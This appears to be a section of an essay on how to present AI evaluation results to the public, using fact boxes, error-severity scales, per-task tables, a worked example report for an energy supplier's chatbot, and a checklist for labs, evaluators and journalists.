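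Splitting a test by type also leaves fewer questions in each row. If the supplier tests 500 questions in the proportions of an ordinary week, only 25 will be about disputed bills, and the 60% will have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. If it tests about 167 questions of each type instead, the margin falls to about 7 points. The supplier can still calculate an overall figure by weighting each type's result by its real share of questions.

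### Fact boxes

A fact box is a short table of the benefits and harms of a choice, usually compared with those of an alternative. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page version for prescription drugs, which gives the share of patients who had each outcome with and without the drug. Its box for Abilify, as an additional treatment for depression, shows that for every 100 patients, 11 more improved substantially on the drug than on a placebo, and 21 more developed severe restlessness. The drug's advertisement gave no figure for the benefit.

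In a trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with fact boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* describes a second trial, in which 219 people saw advertisements for preventive drugs. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 72% of the fact-box group correctly identified how much one drug reduced heart attack risk, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

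These differences are very large, but the boxes contained numbers that the standard advertisements lacked, so the trials can't separate the effect of the table from the effect of the information in it. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 UK residents the same facts about a flu vaccine or about antibiotics for ear infections, either in a fact box or in ordinary text. People with the fact box answered 79.6% of questions correctly, and people with the text 69.7%. The advantage appeared at every level of education, but the format did not change how much people trusted the information or which treatment they chose. The layout helps, but much of the effect in the earlier trials probably came from giving people the numbers at all.

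The supplier could adapt the design by listing right, wrong and declined answers per 100 or 1,000 questions, beside its employees' results on the same questions. Percentages would probably work too. In another trial of 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone were at least as good as percentages combined with counts. Counts may also confuse some readers about the sample size. In the British study, about 8% of the people who left comments mentioned the sample size, and many of them apparently thought "out of 100" meant the researchers had studied only 100 people. A fact box should therefore state separately how many cases the evaluator tested.

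Experts still disagree about how strong the evidence for fact boxes is. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline on health information gave no clear recommendation on them because it could include only two small trials. In the United States, Congress and an advisory committee asked the Food and Drug Administration to consider using fact boxes, but by 2013 the agency wanted at least three more years to decide. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, still recommends fact boxes.

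### Error rates by severity

A fact box can count serious errors separately if the publisher defines "serious". Medicine already has scales for this. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists two, from the World Health Organization and a US health agency, that run from no harm to death. It also lists a scale for the harm a medication error could have done, for use when nobody knows what happened to the patient. AI developers will usually need this kind of scale because they rarely find out what a user did with an answer.

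Examples make the levels easier to apply. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 on which telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5 and suggesting a saline rinse scores 1. A response with several problems gets the score of its worst one, so trivial errors can't add up to a catastrophic score.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, show that experts can apply such definitions on a large scale. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions in cases based on real requests for specialist advice, and their ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which an evaluator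 looking only for false statements would miss.

Publishers can still choose the threshold that suits them. The toolkit on AI assistants and news from the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that 45% of responses had a "significant issue", meaning something that could materially mislead the user. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* adds that 81% had some form of problem. A publisher could truthfully use either number as a headline. If it gives both, with the definitions and a few examples, readers who disagree about what counts as "significant" can use the other figure.

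### Calculators

The supplier could let customers enter how often they ask about each subject and then show the results for that mix. A similar calculator for a detector would ask for the base rate. There is too little research on interactive graphics to recommend them, so the main argument for this design is that it saves readers the arithmetic.

Medical calculators show how a percentage alone can mislead people. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026) reviews tools that estimate a person's risk of breaking a bone. The best known, FRAX, uses the patient's own details but returns only a percentage, without explaining what a fracture could lead to or how much treatment would help. Patients often think a risk of 20% or more is low or intermediate. A calculator that described a chatbot only as "70% accurate" would have the same problem. It should also show how many answers would be seriously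 wrong and what the customer can do about them.

Many readers won't know what to enter, but they may be able to give a range. If a university using the essay detector described earlier thinks between 1% and 5% of its essays are AI-written, between 33% and 72% of the flags are right. Even this wide range shows that a flag alone can't justify punishing a student.

### Grades and stars

A grade shows readers whether a number is good, which they often can't judge for themselves. Most customers, for example, don't know whether 90% is a good score for questions about tariffs. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, report that labels such as "poor" and "excellent" led people to make more use of figures on the quality of care. Stars and ticks can also help people find the better options. But the reviewers warn that such labels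 can bias people and lead them to choices that don't fit their own values.

The main problem is that whoever awards the grade also decides how much each kind of task and error counts. Readers may also not know what the grade measures. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes interviews about colour-coded AI labels in which one person asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Reuel and colleagues chose not to give letter grades. A publisher that wants them could grade each type of task separately against a stated standard, such as employees' results. The supplier's chatbot might then get an A for opening hours and a D for disputed bills.

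*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses "nutrition labels" to summarise how AI models affect their users, and links each score to the conversations behind it so that sceptical readers can check it. Across ten models, the models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%, a difference that a single grade would have hidden.

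### Layers

A publisher can also offer the same results at several lengths, such as one sentence, a one-page summary and the full data. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for designers, similarly recommends that explanations of AI products offer more detail to those who want it.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for short summaries of AI systems. In the study, 235 people wrote emails for or against two hypothetical supermarket systems, using a short card for one and a longer report for the other. Members of the public wrote better emails with the card, averaging 2.92 out of 5 compared with 1.91 with the report, and took about a minute less. Two of the researchers marked the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. A good email shows that the writer could find and use the information, but not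 that they judged the system correctly. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions, which is a reason to keep the full report available.

Reuel and colleagues have built such layers for benchmark results. Their website opens with a plain-language summary, and readers can switch to a more technical view of the same records. The team has not yet systematically tested how well people can use the site.

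The full data let experts find out why two published scores differ. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared format for test results, cites a model that scored 63.7 with one testing program and 48.8 with another on the same benchmark. The format keeps both scores and records which program produced each.

Many people will read only the first sentence, so a developer could hide bad results in the later layers. The first sentence should therefore give the result most likely to change what a reader does, which will rarely be the average.

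### A sample report for the supplier's chatbot

Suppose the supplier tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions of each type, drawn at random from October's customer messages. It gives employees the same questions and uses the same rules to decide which answers are wrong. The numbers here are invented.

| Per 1,000 questions | Opening hours | Tariffs | Disputed bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 990 | 900 | 600 |
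| Declined and passed to an employee | 5 | 40 | 250 |
| Minor errors | 5 | 50 | 110 |
| Serious errors | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Same answer all five times | 980 | 870 | 640 |
| Employees' minor errors | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Employees' serious errors | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Below the table, the supplier adds four notes:

- A serious error is one that could cost a customer £50 or more, interrupt their electricity supply or put them in danger. An example is telling someone to ignore a valid final demand.
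- The test ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 on version 3.2 of the chatbot. The results expire at the next major update, or after six months.
- The test did not cover emergencies, business accounts, languages other than English, or conversations with more than one question.
- Before paying or refusing to pay a disputed bill, customers should check the chatbot's answer with an employee. The average wait is 25 minutes.

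The margin of error on the share of right answers is about 3 percentage points for disputed bills and smaller for the other types. Finding no serious errors about opening hours supports the claim that they occur in fewer than about 3 per 1,000 answers, but not that they never happen.

The chatbot answered only 750 of the 1,000 questions about disputed bills, and 600 of those answers were right. A customer about to ask such a question therefore has a 60% chance of getting a right answer, but once the chatbot has given an answer, there is an 80% chance that it is right. The supplier should explain which chance it means whenever it reports either figure.

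The one-sentence version could read, "In November, our chatbot correctly answered 99 in 100 questions about opening hours but only 60 in 100 about disputed bills, so check any answer about a disputed bill with our staff before acting on it." This leaves out tariffs and the overall average but includes the most important warning.

One reader might be an ordinary customer, for whom 80% of questions are about opening hours, 15% about tariffs and 5% about disputed bills. Another might be a debt adviser at a charity, for whom the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. In 1,000 questions, the chatbot would give the customer 957 right answers and about 21 wrong ones. Employees would make about 20 errors on the same questions, so the customer loses little by using the chatbot and waits much less.

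The adviser would get 699 right answers and about 118 wrong ones, 30 of them serious. Employees would make about 50 errors, 8 of them serious. The adviser should take disputed bills straight to an employee, but can still use the chatbot to look up opening hours.

### When a single figure is enough

A single figure is easier to read than any of these designs. It fits in a headline, and a buyer can use it to compare ten products in a minute. It can also be harder to cherry-pick than a long table. Suppose two models are equally good and chance decides which one leads in each of 14 categories. A developer that chooses the category after seeing the results will almost certainly find one in which its model leads. If everyone agrees on one figure in advance, the developer's model has only an even chance of leading.

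Agreeing on which figure to report isn't enough if developers can choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies had privately tested several versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about two points too high on average. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) checks whether this effect could explain published leads, without claiming that any particular company did this.

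A single accuracy figure is defensible if the system does one narrow task, people use it in much the same way over time, and its errors are all about equally serious. Reading electricity meters from customers' photographs might qualify, since the next reading usually corrects a mistake. Even then, the supplier should state the test conditions, the margin of error and a comparison: "In November 2026, version 3.2 correctly read 985 of 1,000 meter photographs chosen at random, with a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. It declined 5 and misread 10. Employees misread 8 of the same photographs." If the system did much worse on old dial meters, the supplier would need a separate figure for those.

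Giving serious errors more weight can make a single figure useful for a wider range of tasks. Wu and colleagues do this in their overall score for medical advice. Anyone who publishes such a figure should still give the separate error rates beside it.

### Overload, selective reporting and tuning

Longer reports can leave people understanding less. In *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension* (Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2022), 1,119 American adults with arthritis or related conditions received a leaflet about an invented drug. Extra explanation of the warnings and side effects lowered their understanding of the side effects.

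Additional text can also help. In one of Schwartz and Woloshin's trials, 71% of people who read a brief explanation chose a cholesterol drug that had been shown to prevent heart attacks over one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. Without the explanation, 59% did. The explanation may have helped because it was directly relevant to the choice. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication* recommends doing the calculations for readers and helping them see what the numbers mean. The supplier should therefore put details such as its sampling method in the full report and keep the instruction about disputed bills on the first page.

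A developer could also choose flattering categories. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that AI companies often publish their own evaluations selectively. The supplier can reduce this problem by choosing the categories from its customer records before the test and including those in which errors would do the most harm. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* suggests showing missing evidence as empty cells in a standard table. An empty column headed "Emergencies" would be harder to overlook than a missing one. But a developer that designs its own table can leave the column out, so an industry body or regulator would have to set the categories.

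Developers can also tune their systems to whatever a report measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. More detailed reports don't prevent this, because a developer can tune for five categories just as it can for one.

Private test questions help more. Wu and colleagues published some of their medical cases and kept the rest secret. To see whether they could detect cheating, they had two models memorise the public cases. Both models then got nearly perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern. An even easier option for the supplier is to draw new questions from recent customer messages for each test.

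### Updates, costs and signatures

The results can be out of date as soon as the supplier changes the chatbot. *GardenBench* describes an evaluation light enough to run every day. Small daily tests can catch a sudden breakdown but will miss gradual changes. If each test uses 100 new questions, a fall from 90% to 85% could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 new questions, that would be unlikely. A sensible schedule would be a small test every day or week and a full one after each major update.

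Small developers may object to the cost. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on one benchmark, but a useful report can cost far less. If employees spend five minutes marking each of 300 answers, 100 for each type of question, the work takes 25 hours. The margin of error for disputed bills would be about 10 points, and if employees found no serious errors in 100 answers, the company could claim only that the rate was "below 3%". The test would still be large enough to show that the chatbot does much worse on disputed bills than on opening hours. A company selling medical advice should do a much larger test.

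It also matters who runs the test. Reuel and colleagues examined nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers usually have no second result to check a claim against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

Approval by an outside body doesn't guarantee a complete report. Drug companies write the labels for their products and the FDA approves them, but *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* cites a study which found that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important. Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

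For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the supplier could run the test itself and have an outsider choose the questions and re-mark some of the answers. The outsider should be free to publish any disagreement, and a named manager should sign the report. For a system that gives medical or legal advice, an independent organisation should run the whole test. This arrangement is a proposal, and companies may resist giving outsiders the right to publish.

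### Testing a report on readers

A supplier can test whether people understand its report before releasing it. It could start by asking ten or so customers to read a draft and explain it in their own words. The group should include some people who find numbers difficult. If several think that "per 1,000 questions" means 1,000 customers complained, the supplier can fix the wording before paying for a larger test.

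The supplier should then randomly give one group of readers the new report and another group either the old one or a plain-text version. Comparing the new report with a plain-text version shows whether the layout helps, but only if both contain the same facts. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* points out that a simple online survey can test this cheaply. The supplier needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of readers who answer a question correctly.

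The questions should cover what readers need to know and do:

- Out of 100 questions about disputed bills, how many does the chatbot answer correctly?
- Which kinds of question did the supplier not test?
- The chatbot says you can ignore this bill. What would you do next?

Brick and colleagues first tried their questions on about 100 people, found some of the questions too easy and made the test harder. The supplier should also set a pass mark before seeing the results, such as 80% of readers choosing to check the answer about the bill. To measure appropriate reliance, it would have to record which right and wrong chatbot answers people accept.

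People may also forget what they read. About six weeks after the British trial, participants who had seen the fact box answered only 29.8% of the questions correctly from memory, and those who had seen the text answered 27.7% correctly. So a reliability report that customers see only when they open an account will be of little use later. The supplier should show the warning about disputed bills when someone asks about one.

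### A checklist for labs, evaluators and journalists

Some of these recommendations follow from arithmetic or experiments, while others are proposals that still need testing.

| For | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Give results for each main type of task, with the number of cases | Arithmetic |
| Labs | Put the figures in a short table with the same denominator throughout | Trials and expert reviews on health information |
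| Labs | Count serious errors and declined answers separately, and define "serious" | Proposal |
| Labs | State the version, test date and untested uses, and tell readers what to check | Mostly proposal |
| Evaluators | Choose the categories and the headline figure before the test | Arithmetic |
| Evaluators | Keep some questions private or use new ones each time | Experiment with AI models |
| Evaluators | Test the report on readers and publish the result | Expert recommendation |
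| Journalists | Ask which tasks the figure covers and what the percentage is a share of | Arithmetic |
| Journalists | Give both error rates instead of only "half the errors" | Experiments on health information |
| Journalists | Say who ran the test and how people do without the system | Proposal |
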